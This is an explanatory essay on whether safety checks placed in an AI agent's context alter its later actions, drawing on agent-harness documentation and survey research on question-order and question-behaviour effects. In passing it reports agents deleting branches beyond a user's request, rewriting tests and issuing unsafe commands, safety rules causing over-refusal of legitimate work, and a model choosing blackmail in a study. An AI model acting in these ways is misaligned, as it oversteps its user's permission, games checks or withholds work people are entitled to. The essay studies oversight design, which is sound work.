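# Do safety checks inside an AI agent's context change what it does next?

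## What is an in-context safety check, and what would count as contamination?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads some text, chooses an action such as running a command, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Companies let agents edit code and run commands on servers, often with nobody watching each step, so they build in safety checks. Some of these run in separate software that the agent never reads. Others add text that the agent does read, such as a question about whether the user allowed the next action, or a notice that the system blocked a command.

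An in-context safety check is a safety check whose text stays in the agent's context for at least one later step. Contamination is a change in the agent's later behaviour that the check causes but its designers did not intend. A similar effect has occurred in opinion polling, where asking Americans about Bill Clinton's honesty first changed their answers about Al Gore's. Whether agents show anything similar is an empirical question, but the way they work gives a reason to investigate it.

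### The agent loop

A model's context window is everything it can read when it produces its next output. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, controls what goes in. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. One user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

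In Codex, each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt has not changed. So when a user changes the permission settings mid-run, Codex appends a message about the change instead of editing the old message. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accumulates text in the same way. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the context does not reset between turns, and every tool input and output is added to it.

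A check that the harness inserts at step 12 is still in the context at step 13, and normally at step 40, so the model has the full wording available each time it acts. Because every token (a word or piece of a word) can draw on all the tokens before it, the check could affect any later step, but this doesn't show that it does.

The text can leave the context in a few ways, each with drawbacks. A developer could delete it, but Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* advises against this because the provider must then reprocess everything after that point and, on recent Claude models, the stored reasoning in every later turn becomes invalid. A beta option dated August 2026 lets a developer mark a message so that it disappears once the next user message or tool result arrives. This removes the reminder, but whatever the model wrote while the reminder was in context stays.

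Compaction, in which the harness replaces older messages with a summary when the window is nearly full, is probably the most common way for a safety check to leave the context. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code re-reads the project's main instruction file after compaction and re-inserts standing rules. A check that arrived as an ordinary message has no such guarantee, and the summary may keep, paraphrase or drop it. In Codex, the developer may not be able to find out which happened because, as Bolin describes, the compacted history includes an encrypted item.

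### Questions, reminders and notices

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear old files from a server because the disk is nearly full. The agent lists the directories, finds what is using the space and deletes last year's logs. At step 12, it is about to delete a folder of database backups. The harness inserts a question: "Does your next action stay within what the user allowed?" The agent answers Yes or No, and the run continues for another thirty steps.

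The case is invented but realistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

The step-12 check is a question that the agent must answer, and both the harness's question and the agent's reply stay in the context. An operator might include this check to stop a bad deletion, or only to have something to log.

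A reminder gives an instruction and needs no reply, such as "delete only files in the folders the user named". Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions for one of the company's chat models, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may insert when a classifier fires or some other condition holds, including an ethics reminder, a cyber warning and a reminder for long conversations. The malware reminder in Claude Code was a similar instruction, given to an agent. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) presents a more elaborate version, with 15 rules distilled from 461 records of coding agents' failures. The agent loads the relevant rules before it acts. One rule is to preview the exact targets before changing any files. The rules are only text in the context, and nothing enforces them.

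A notice reports something that has happened, usually a warning or a blocked action. Anthropic's documentation for hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the agent's loop, gives an example much like the file-clearing agent. The agent tries to run a command that deletes a folder and its contents. A script inspects the command and denies it, and the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason. Real messages often mix the kinds. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives both a notice of the denial and a reminder to look for a safer path and not to work around the block.

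The harness could instead put the step-12 question to a separate model. In auto mode, such a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether a risky action may run. If it allows the action, it adds no text to the agent's context. This kind of check is an out-of-band monitor. When it blocks an action, however, the denial enters the agent's context as a tool result, so the same system acts as an in-context check on that step.

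### Which effects are contamination?

Call the agent's history just before the check h, the check c, and some class of later actions S. S might be "deletes a file outside the folders the user named, within the next ten steps". The total effect of the check on S is

P(S | h, c) − P(S | h)

or in words, the probability that the agent does something in S when it continues from h with the check in its context, minus the probability when it continues from the same h without it. These are probabilities because a model samples its output, so two runs from an identical context can diverge. The effect is "total" because it includes everything that follows from the check, such as the agent's answer and any change of plan it writes down.

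In a made-up example, someone restarts the file-clearing agent from step 12 many times, half the time with the question and half without. The agent deletes something off limits in 15% of runs without the question and 5% with it, so the effect on that class of actions is minus 10 percentage points. Suppose the question also lowers the share of runs in which the agent finishes clearing the files it was allowed to clear, from 90% to 78%. That is a second, unwanted effect of the same check, on a different S.

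Both terms must share the same h. Many harnesses run a check only when a command looks dangerous, so in ordinary logs the checked runs were already riskier before the check. Comparing them with unchecked runs would mostly measure when the harness runs a check.

Subtractions of this form are already common in research on language models. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) defines a "sentence effect" as the probability of a completion with an added sentence minus its probability in the same prompt without that sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates how much one sentence in a model's reasoning affects a later one by comparing runs that contain the earlier sentence with runs in which a sentence of different meaning replaces it. An operator deciding whether to add a check at all needs to compare runs with and without it, but finding out whether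 the check's *content* matters requires a comparison with other text in its place.

Only part of a safety check's total effect is contamination. If a reminder stops the agent from deleting the backups, that is its intended effect. Dai and Wang tested their rules by running Claude Code on 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Each task contained one step designed to provoke bad behaviour. With the rules, abnormal runs, such as those where the agent rewrote tests or issued unsafe commands, fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and successful completions rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But Dai and Wang also name over-refusal, in which the agent declines legitimate work, as the main limitation of rules learned this way. They required every rule to be "non-interfering with legitimate work", so by their own standard the drop in abnormal runs is not contamination, but any needless refusals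 that the rules cause are.

It isn't always easy to tell an intended effect from contamination. If the question at step 12 makes the agent more careful about backups at step 35, the operator might be pleased, but that doesn't show they intended it. Almost any result can be made to look intended afterwards, so the operator has to write down what the check is for before looking at the results. If a question is only meant to record the agent's view, it should have no effect on later actions, so any change it causes is contamination, even a welcome one.

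A second problem arises even when a check works as intended, because behaviour recorded with the check present may not describe the agent without it. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the model, tools and permissions were the same in both conditions, and only the added guidance differed. Someone who had seen only the guarded runs would have concluded that the agent goes wrong about a quarter of the time on such tasks, but without the guidance it went wrong more than two thirds of the time. The tasks were traps, so neither rate is a good guide to everyday use, but the gap between them shows how much the guidance changed the agent's behaviour. A company that tests an agent with reminders and then ships it without them has not tested the version it ships. The same problem can occur within a single run if compaction drops the check at step 60 and the operator keeps relying on the agent's earlier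 behaviour to predict what it will do next.

### Four possible sources of the effect

The step-12 question could change what the agent does next in several ways, and a single number for the total effect would not separate them.

One way a check could affect the agent is by adding text to its context. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models and found that putting a sentence in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat it, even if the sentence is false or irrelevant. For example, if the prompt contains "Paris is part of France" and asks which country Tokyo is in, the model becomes more likely to reply with the Paris sentence. Larger models showed less of this effect, but the context had more influence on their other replies. A check that mentions the backups folder keeps that folder's name in the context for the rest of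 the run, which might steer the agent away from the folder or make the folder a more likely target.

Asking an agent a safety question may affect it regardless of how it answers. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used probes to measure concepts such as focus and impulsivity from the internal activity of eight fairly small models. Asking a model to rate itself shifted these measurements by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a bland question about the length of its last reply shifted them just as far. Martorell and Bianchi discarded each question afterwards, so they measured the effect at the moment of answering, not what happens when the question stays in context. An agent that has answered a question about permission might start seeking approval for every file, or it might equally treat permission as settled and stop considering it.

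The agent's answer also stays in its context. Once it has written "Yes", the context contains its own statement that deleting the backups was within bounds. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) set a model's first answer to Yes or No, changing a single token, and measured how far its answer to a different question moved. The direction of the shift varied with the questions and the model's training, and in one model with the system prompt. These were one-word answers to questions such as whether chess is a sport, so the results may not apply to an agent deleting files. A Yes might make the agent more willing to delete something else, or more careful to stay within the limit it has just affirmed. A No could lead it to abandon the whole job.

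Finally, the harness may send back a verdict. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents that use tools, compared bare denials with denials that included feedback. With feedback, blocked calls across all the models fell from 983 to 719. Agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%, by meeting the missing requirement and trying again. So the wording of a verdict can matter as well as the decision. The feedback helped in that study, but a denial could also make an agent wary of acceptable deletions, and an approval could encourage it to push further.

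Any of the four might also do nothing. In *Thought Branches* (2025), handwritten sentences inserted into a model's reasoning mostly had close to zero effect on whether it went on to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing, and the model often ignored them or quickly moved past them. Replacement sentences sampled from the model itself changed its plans more often. If that carries over to agents, the agent's own Yes would matter more than the harness's question. But it may well not, because the harness's question is a message from the operator, which developers train models to follow, while the inserted sentences were stray text in the model's reasoning. A total effect near zero also would not prove that every source is inert, because a question that makes the agent more careful and a Yes that makes it less careful could cancel out.

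## How do earlier survey questions change later answers?

Pollsters have known since at least the 1940s that one question can change the answer to the next. To measure this question-order effect, researchers usually split respondents at random into two halves, ask everyone the same two questions and reverse the order for one half. Any difference between the halves that is too large to be sampling error comes from the order. Researchers can't restart a person from a chosen point, as they can an agent, so they have to compare different people. The two halves are alike only on average, and detecting a shift of a few percentage points takes hundreds of respondents.

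### The Clinton and Gore poll

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) takes the results from David Moore's 2002 review of order effects.

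| Share answering yes | As first question | As second question |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

Both gaps in the table compare different groups of people, since nobody can answer both questions first. A pollster who had used only the Clinton-first order would have found 50% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, a gap of 10 points. One who had used only the Gore-first order would have found 57% for Clinton and 68% for Gore, a gap of 11 points. Neither pollster could have told from those answers that the order mattered.

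*Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) cites a Gallup poll from 3 October 1997 in which 56% called Clinton honest and 47% called Gore honest, the reverse of September's ranking. Opinion can move that far in a month for many reasons, so only the random split within a single poll isolates the effect of question order.

Moore's explanation is that Americans saw the two men as very similar, so people who had just judged one brought their answer about the other closer to that judgment.

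### The pressure to be consistent

In 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley found a much larger effect when they asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters from other countries. When this question came first, 37% said yes, according to *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018). When it came after a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters, 73% said yes. Order also affected answers to the question about Russia, with about 90% saying yes when it came first and about 66% when it came second.

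Survey researchers attribute this to a norm of evenhandedness. People who have just claimed a right of entry for American reporters notice at the second question that fairness would give communist reporters the same right, while people who have just refused entry to communist reporters can be fair only by refusing it to American reporters too.

Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller effect. Support for admitting communist reporters rose from 55% to 75% when the question about American reporters came first. Without that earlier question, support had risen from 37% in 1948 to 55%, while support after it had barely changed. Probably the norm was about as strong as before, and it changed fewer answers because Americans had become less hostile to communist reporters. Rising education could also explain the smaller effect, because educated people might think of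 fairness without a prompt, but Stark and colleagues found no consistent link with education in their own experiments.

Those experiments included a stricter test of the norm. In 1947, Gallup had asked whether labour unions should be allowed to spend money to help elect candidates, and whether businesses should. Stark and colleagues put both questions to 11 samples in ten countries between 2013 and 2015. If fairness causes the effect, it should appear only where people favour one group over the other. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, people accepted union money more readily, and asking about unions first raised support for business money. In Denmark and Taiwan, people preferred businesses, and asking about businesses first raised support for union money (from 33% to 38% in Denmark). In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people rated the two about equally, order made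 no detectable difference. Iceland's results only partly fitted the prediction. This is good evidence for the fairness explanation, because the direction of the effect changed when the preference did.

It is harder to tell whether question order changes people's opinions or only the answers they give. In Gallup's *How Question Order Affects Attitudes on Affirmative Action*, 45% favoured affirmative action for racial minorities when that question came first, and 53% did when it followed a question about affirmative action for women. Gallup suggests that people who have just supported programmes for women feel obliged to say they support programmes for minorities too, "even if they don't". Only white men's answers depended on the order, so the average over all respondents understated the effect on them.

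### Why an earlier question can pull or push

In 1988, Tourangeau and Rasinski divided answering an attitude question into four stages: interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and memories, combining them into a judgement, and reporting an answer, sometimes after adjusting it to look consistent or acceptable. An earlier question can affect any of these stages. In Gallup's poll, the first question may have affected reporting, by leading white men to say they supported a programme they privately opposed, or retrieval and judgement, by making them think about fairness and weigh it sincerely. The poll's percentages can't distinguish between these explanations because they would be the same in both cases.

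In a 1991 paper, *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked people in Germany how satisfied they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.32 when the life question came first and 0.67 when the marriage question came first. People who had just been thinking about their marriage used it to judge their life, which raised life ratings among the happily married and lowered them among the unhappily married. Shifts like these can cancel out in the average, so a researcher who compared only the mean life ratings could miss the effect.

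Another group also answered the marriage question first, but after an introduction announcing two questions, one about marriage and one about life as a whole. The correlation fell to 0.18, probably because of a rule of ordinary conversation. Bless, Strack and Schwarz argue in *The Informative Functions of Research Procedures* that people in studies apply everyday rules to researchers' questions, including the rule that each contribution should be informative. People who have just described their marriage, and who hear the next question as part of the same conversation, assume the questioner wants something new and answer about the rest of their life. This explanation fits well with the similar correlation, 0.20, found when the researchers explicitly asked people to leave their marriage aside.

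These shifts may be unusually large. Schimmack and Oishi pooled studies of this kind in 2005 and found that question order generally had only a weak influence on life-satisfaction ratings.

In the marriage experiment, the introduction removed the earlier question's pull on the next answer. An earlier question can also push the next answer away. *Constructing reality and its alternatives* (Schwarz and Bless, 1991) offers a model of both effects. If people treat what the earlier question brought to mind as part of what they are now judging, their judgement moves towards it, which is called assimilation. If they leave it out, they may use it as a standard of comparison, and their judgement can move away from it, which is called contrast. In a later experiment, Schwarz and Bless had German students think about a politician involved in a scandal. The students then rated politicians in general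 as less trustworthy, but rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy. The disgraced politician belongs to the group "politicians in general", so the bad impression counts towards the group's rating, while other individual politicians look better by comparison.

Gallup found a contrast of this kind in March 1995, when it asked whether Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole, both Republican leaders, were honest and trustworthy. Among people who answered yes or no, 48% trusted Gingrich when asked about him first, and 41% did when asked about him after Dole. Trust in Dole was 69% when he came first and 71% when he came second, a difference within sampling error. The gap between the two men grew from 21 points when each was asked about first to 31 when each was asked about second. The Clinton and Gore poll had almost the same design and wording, but its gap shrank.

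Researchers may reproduce an effect reliably and still disagree about its cause. In 1979, Schuman and Presser found that 61% of Americans would allow a married woman an abortion because she wanted no more children, but only 48% would if they were first asked about abortion in the case of a likely serious birth defect. One explanation is contrast, where wanting no more children seems a weaker reason after a stronger one. Another is the conversational rule, under which people assume that the second question excludes birth defects because the interviewer has already asked about them. Stark and colleagues found the effect in every country they studied except Japan, with drops ranging from 3 percentage points in Sweden to 21 in Germany. Neither explanation predicts the drops in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people accepted the two reasons about equally when each came first.

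### Political questions and life ratings

From 2008, Gallup asked about a thousand Americans a day to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. In *The Financial Crisis and the Well-being of Americans* (2012), the economist Angus Deaton used the ratings to follow the crisis, and found that the political questions asked just before the ladder had changed the ratings more than the crisis had. In early 2009, Gallup began leaving out the political questions for a random half of respondents. People who were still asked them rated their lives more than half a rung lower than those who weren't.

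Gallup then added a question between the political questions and the ladder question, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. Deaton and the psychologist Arthur Stone returned to the data in 2016 and described the original effect as a carry-over from people's political answers to their ratings of their own lives. A smaller example comes from a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*. After a question about George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% of people said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% without that question.

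The buffer's success is encouraging, but the buffer was itself an earlier question. It got people thinking about their personal lives just before they rated their lives, so it may have replaced one influence with a more relevant one. Its success also doesn't settle how the political questions affected other answers. Deaton found that those effects lasted well into the interview and reached people's reports of their emotions and their satisfaction with their standard of living. Someone could try a buffer on an agent by putting neutral text between a safety question and the next risky action, but the safety question would remain in the context word for word.

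### The QQ equality

Order effects can go in either direction, but they seem to obey a common constraint. For two yes-or-no questions A and B, the QQ equality (for "quantum question") is

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The left side is the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other when A comes first, and the right side is the same share when B comes first. The equality therefore holds when reversing the order leaves that share unchanged, even if the percentage who say yes to either question changes.

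The Clinton and Gore poll satisfies it closely, because question order hardly changed the share of people who trusted only one of the two men. Among people with an opinion, 4.5% of the Clinton-first half trusted only Clinton and 17.7% trusted only Gore, about 22.1% in total. In the Gore-first half, the figures were 2.6% and 19.9%, about 22.5% in total. Order had a larger effect on the other answers. The share who trusted both men was 49% with Clinton first and 56% with Gore first, and the share who trusted neither was 29% and 21%.

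Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 72 datasets, including all 66 available Pew surveys from the previous decade that had varied the order of two questions. According to results reproduced in Costello and Watts's *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, the Pew surveys together showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004), but their departures from the equality were no larger than expected by chance (p = 0.46). A survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically, so datasets with large effects are more informative. The departures were also small in the 17 datasets with an order effect above 0.10 (the Clinton and Gore poll scores 0.15).

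Wang and Busemeyer had derived the equality in advance from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics but doesn't assume that the brain works by quantum physics. The model represents a person's beliefs as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction or set of directions. Giving an answer turns the arrow towards that answer, and the next answer depends on where the arrow now points. It is impressive for a psychological model to predict a pattern this exactly without fitting any numbers to the data, but much simpler processes also satisfy the equality, so it doesn't show that the model is right.

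Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves this for plain repetition. Suppose people would say yes to A with probability a and to B with probability b if each question came first. On the second question they repeat their first answer with probability r, and otherwise answer as if there had been no earlier question. Their two answers can differ only when they don't repeat, so the probability of mixed answers is

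(1 − r) × [a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b]

Swapping a and b leaves this unchanged, so the QQ equality holds exactly. Question order still has an effect, because the yes-rate for B moves from b to b + r(a − b), which is closer to a.

Repetition this simple always produces assimilation, so it can't explain the Gingrich and Dole poll. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, a reply to Wang and colleagues, describes a broader family of classical repeat-choice models that can also produce the equality and that fit the data about as well as the quantum model. Costello and Watts derive the equality from a classical model of priming, in which a first question makes some memories easier to sample for the second. The simplest quantum models also imply further equations, which *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem,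 Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) found that most of the available datasets violate. That leaves only more complicated quantum models, which are harder to test.

The equality also doesn't predict which way answers will move. The Clinton and Gore poll shows assimilation and the Gingrich and Dole poll shows contrast, yet both deviate from the equality by only 0.3 percentage points.

Costello and Watts note that it does not appear to hold when other questions come between the two. It also failed clearly in a 1999 Gallup poll on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. Interviewers explained the gambling charges against each player before asking about him, and support for each man was 12 or 13 points lower when his question came second. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the model should fail here because it assumes that only the previous answer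 changes the context, and these respondents had also heard new information. A harness that inserts a reminder or a notice between two of an agent's steps breaks the same assumption.

### When order effects are large

Researchers tend to remember the experiments that worked, and they often choose pairs of questions that they expect to interact. In *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019) used less selective data from a 53-question Facebook survey with randomly ordered questions. They estimated how each question affected the answer to the next and found no large, persistent effects. About 10% of the possible pairs showed any effect, usually below 0.2 standard deviations, and the results changed depending on which half of the pairs they analysed. The largest effect of a question's position in the survey was about 0.3 standard deviations.

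A "small" effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split. By that standard, the Clinton and Gore shifts, at 7 and 8 points, are also small, and the reporter effect, at 36 points, is exceptional. More importantly, most pairs showed no detectable effect. Similarly, only 17 of the 72 datasets in the 2014 collection had an order effect above 0.10, even though the collection included four surveys chosen because they had order effects.

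The large effects mostly involve closely related questions. In the reporter experiment, the second question repeats the first with the countries swapped, so inconsistent answers are easy to notice. The effect is larger when people strongly prefer one side, because they have more inconsistency to correct. Broad questions, such as how life is going as a whole, let people base their answers on whatever is on their minds.

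People also seem easier to influence when they have no ready answer. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, expect order effects mainly when a pair of questions is unfamiliar and people have to work out an answer on the spot. They cite field experiments during the 1988 and 1992 American presidential campaigns, in which order effects on opinions about issues shrank as the election approached. By then people had probably heard and discussed the issues many times. That explanation is plausible, but other things also change during a campaign.

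If agents behaved like survey respondents, a question about permission just before an action that might exceed it could well have a large effect, because the question and the action are adjacent and closely related. An unrelated question should usually have little effect. But the comparison may not fully hold, since even a bland question had a large effect on models' internal activity in Martorell and Bianchi's experiments.

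## Does being questioned change what people do?

Question-order experiments mostly measure what people say next, but an operator who puts a safety question in an agent's context cares more about what the agent does, such as whether it deletes the backups or abandons the job. The closer human comparison is the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about an action changes how likely they are to take it. Researchers typically test for this by asking a random half of a group whether they expect to do something, asking the other half nothing or something unrelated, and later counting how many in each half did it.

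### Predicting one's own conduct

In a 1980 study, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49% said they would. When the same people later received a real request, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. People had overestimated their generosity, but predicting it apparently made them more generous. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing". He found the same pattern for conduct that people disapprove of. They underestimated how likely they were to do it, and did it less after making the prediction.

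*Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues, 1987) reports a phone experiment with 60 Ohio State University students on the evening before the 1984 American presidential election. All 60 said they had registered to vote on campus. Callers asked every student where the polling place was and when it opened, then asked a random 32 whether they expected to vote. All 32 said yes. Excluding four students who claimed to have voted elsewhere, 87% of those asked whether they expected to vote did so, compared with 62% of the others.

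The 25-point rise in turnout rests on very few people, and it would not have been statistically significant if one more student in the comparison group had voted. The callers also asked students who expected to vote to give their main reason, so the experiment can't separate the effect of predicting from the effect of giving a reason. In a similar experiment a month earlier, with 62 unregistered students, registration was about 10 points higher among those asked a prediction question, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout* repeated the voting study with a larger group that better represented the American electorate and found no evidence of the effect.

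Market researchers have found similar effects on purchases. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) used a national sample of more than 40,000 people and found that asking people once whether they intended to buy a car raised car purchases over the next six months by more than 35%. This is a relative increase. Few people buy a car in any six months, so the question produced at most a few extra sales per hundred people. But repeated questions made people with low intentions less likely to buy. A harness that asks an agent the same safety question before every risky command might also get a different result from one that asks it once.

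### Surveys that only raised a subject

A reminder in an agent's context brings up a subject without asking for a prediction, as an ordinary household survey does. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) reports five field experiments on whether such surveys affect behaviour. The researchers randomly chose whom to survey about health or household finances, then measured the use of a related product without relying on self-reports. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products in Kenya and the purchase of health insurance in two experiments in the Philippines. The surveys had no detectable effect on borrowing from microlenders in Morocco and India.

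In one of the Philippine experiments, surveyed households were 25% more likely to buy insurance, even though the offer could come several months after the interview. Jed Friedman explains in the World Bank's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation* that the households probably weren't trying to please the researchers, because at most six of the survey's hundreds of questions were about insurance and the interviewers never contacted the households again. None of the five surveys asked about intentions. Zwane and colleagues suggest that the questions drew attention to a need people had neglected. People may already have been thinking about borrowing, which would explain why the surveys didn't affect it.

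Treurniet (2021) found a similar result in *The Impact of Being Surveyed on the Adoption of Agricultural Technology*, an experiment with 2,572 Kenyan farmers whose maize was at risk from aflatoxin, a fungal poison. Interviewers surveyed 876 of them, asking up to 158 questions, of which at most nine concerned aflatoxin or ways to prevent it. A few weeks later, all the farmers could buy a half-price product that protects maize. Being surveyed raised the share who bought it, measured from sales records, by 9.2 percentage points. Farmers who turn up for an interview may be more likely to buy anyway, so Treurniet based this estimate on the random order in which the researchers had selected farmers, rather than simply comparing those who took part with those who didn't.

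Treurniet can't say whether the questions drew attention to the problem, signalled what the researchers approved of, or made farmers feel watched. A safety question could affect an agent in similar ways. For example, an agent asked whether its next deletion stays within what the user allowed can also infer that the operator considers this step risky.

The survey may also have hidden the effect of a price offer. Half the farmers' groups were offered a higher price for safe maize. The offer led farmers who hadn't taken the survey to buy more of the product, but it had no detectable effect on surveyed farmers. This difference could be due to chance. However, Zwane and colleagues found the same pattern in Kenya, where households that interviewers visited every two weeks treated their water much more often than households they visited twice a year. Cleaner water at the source had no detectable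 benefit for the frequently visited households, probably because they had already made their water safer. Likewise, an operator who tests a new safeguard on an agent that is also getting safety questions could conclude that the safeguard does nothing, when it would have helped an agent that didn't get the questions.

### How large the effect is

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests with about 55,000 participants. Asking people whether they intended to do something, or predicted they would, shifted their behaviour by an average of 0.24 standard deviations, or about 12 percentage points for an action that half of people would take anyway. The effect was about as large when behaviour was measured through records or direct observation as when people reported it themselves, so people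 weren't merely claiming to have acted as they predicted.

The average is probably too high. Small studies in the collection tended to report larger effects, as you would expect if small studies that found nothing had stayed unpublished. Wood and colleagues used a standard method to estimate how many studies were missing. When they added 18 hypothetical studies to compensate, the average fell to 0.15, or 7 to 8 points.

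In another 2015 review, Rodrigues and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.09, or 4 to 5 points. They included only studies of health behaviour that assigned people to groups at random. Wood's estimate for health behaviour alone was 0.29, more than three times as high. In a commentary on Wood's review, Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016) attribute part of the gap to what each team counted as health behaviour. Wood's team, for instance, classed blood donation as helping others. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their own studies in a similar way, their estimate for health rose to 0.14. They suspect that the non-randomised studies in Wood's review also inflated its estimate. In a third meta-analysis, Wilding and colleagues (2016) pooled 94 tests and also found an effect of 0.14, with smaller effects in the more carefully controlled studies.

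Researchers using statistical corrections can only guess at the unpublished results, and there may be many. Researchers often add a test of this effect to a larger study and don't report it if they find nothing. Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a study before running it, makes this harder. For their 2015 review, Rodrigues and colleagues found only one preregistered trial, which looked at alcohol misuse among students and found no effect. Two large trials published soon afterwards, on bowel cancer screening and organ donor registration, also found no effect.

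Those two trials also included questions about how much people would regret not acting, so they did not test a plain question. In Wood's review, studies with regret questions had an average effect of only 0.08, which was not distinguishable from zero. People may find such questions manipulative and resist them. Still, the best-controlled studies had the smallest effects, so the true effect of a plain question in everyday life is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.24.

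The effect was larger in laboratories (0.38) than in the field (0.17). But 91% of the laboratory studies measured behaviour immediately after the question, against 4% of the field studies, so the difference could be due to the delay as much as the setting. An agent usually acts immediately after a check, so the laboratory figure is more relevant. However, laboratory participants were mostly students, who may have felt pressure to do what they had told the experimenter they would.

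For risky or undesirable behaviour, the average effect was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. This is the category closest to what safety checks are for, and the one where studies disagreed most. Some found that people ate less fatty food after being asked about it, while others found that people used illegal drugs more after being asked about them. *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors* cites a study in which questions about drinking cut alcohol consumption by 18% a year later. The near-zero average could therefore mean that questions about risky behaviour have no effect, or that they reduce it in some people and increase it in others.

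### Why a question might change conduct

One explanation is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, and people then act on it more consistently. Morwitz and Fitzsimons, in *The Mere-Measurement Effect*, tested this with 285 American students and five Canadian chocolate bars that none of them could buy at home. The students read ratings of the bars and wrote a sentence or two about why they liked or disliked one of them. Some then answered a general question about how likely they would be to try a Canadian bar, and finally everyone chose a bar to take. Those who answered this question were more likely than the others to choose a bar they had just been thinking about if they liked it, and less likely if they disliked it.

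The general question changed which bar people took, even though it didn't name one. A safety question could similarly affect actions it doesn't mention, in a direction that depends on what the agent has already written about those actions.

Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their conduct doesn't match their standards. Someone who says they will vote, and remembers not voting last time, can relieve the discomfort by voting. A meta-analysis by Spangenberg and colleagues, covering 104 studies and more than two million participants, favours this explanation, according to UC Irvine's *Will you cast a presidential ballot on Nov. 8?* (2016). Wood and colleagues found little support for it. In their analysis, questions affected shopping more than helping others. If discomfort were the cause, the effect on helping should be larger, because people feel more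 obliged to help.

Wood and colleagues didn't find much support for the attitude explanation either. On its own, their measure of how easily attitudes came to mind was related to the size of the effect, but it explained almost none of the variation between studies, and the relation was no longer reliable once they considered other factors. These tests were weak because few studies had measured people's attitudes or discomfort, so the reviewers had to estimate both from descriptions of the studies. The effect could also have different causes in different settings.

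Discomfort is the explanation that least obviously applies to a language model. But a model could act in line with an earlier answer without feeling anything, because that answer is in its context.

### When a question creates the judgement it measures

Both explanations assume that people already have an attitude or a standard. In 1988, Feldman and Lynch argued that a question can also create the judgement it is supposed to measure. If people have no stored answer, they construct one on the spot, and it can then guide what they say and do next. It does so only if it comes to mind at the next decision and seems more informative than anything else that comes to mind. An answer about a familiar matter should have less influence, because people have better information to draw on.

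The evidence on familiarity is mixed. Morwitz and colleagues found that questioning had weaker effects on people who had owned the product before, but studies of blood donation found stronger effects on experienced donors. Across all the studies in Wood's review, experience made no reliable difference.

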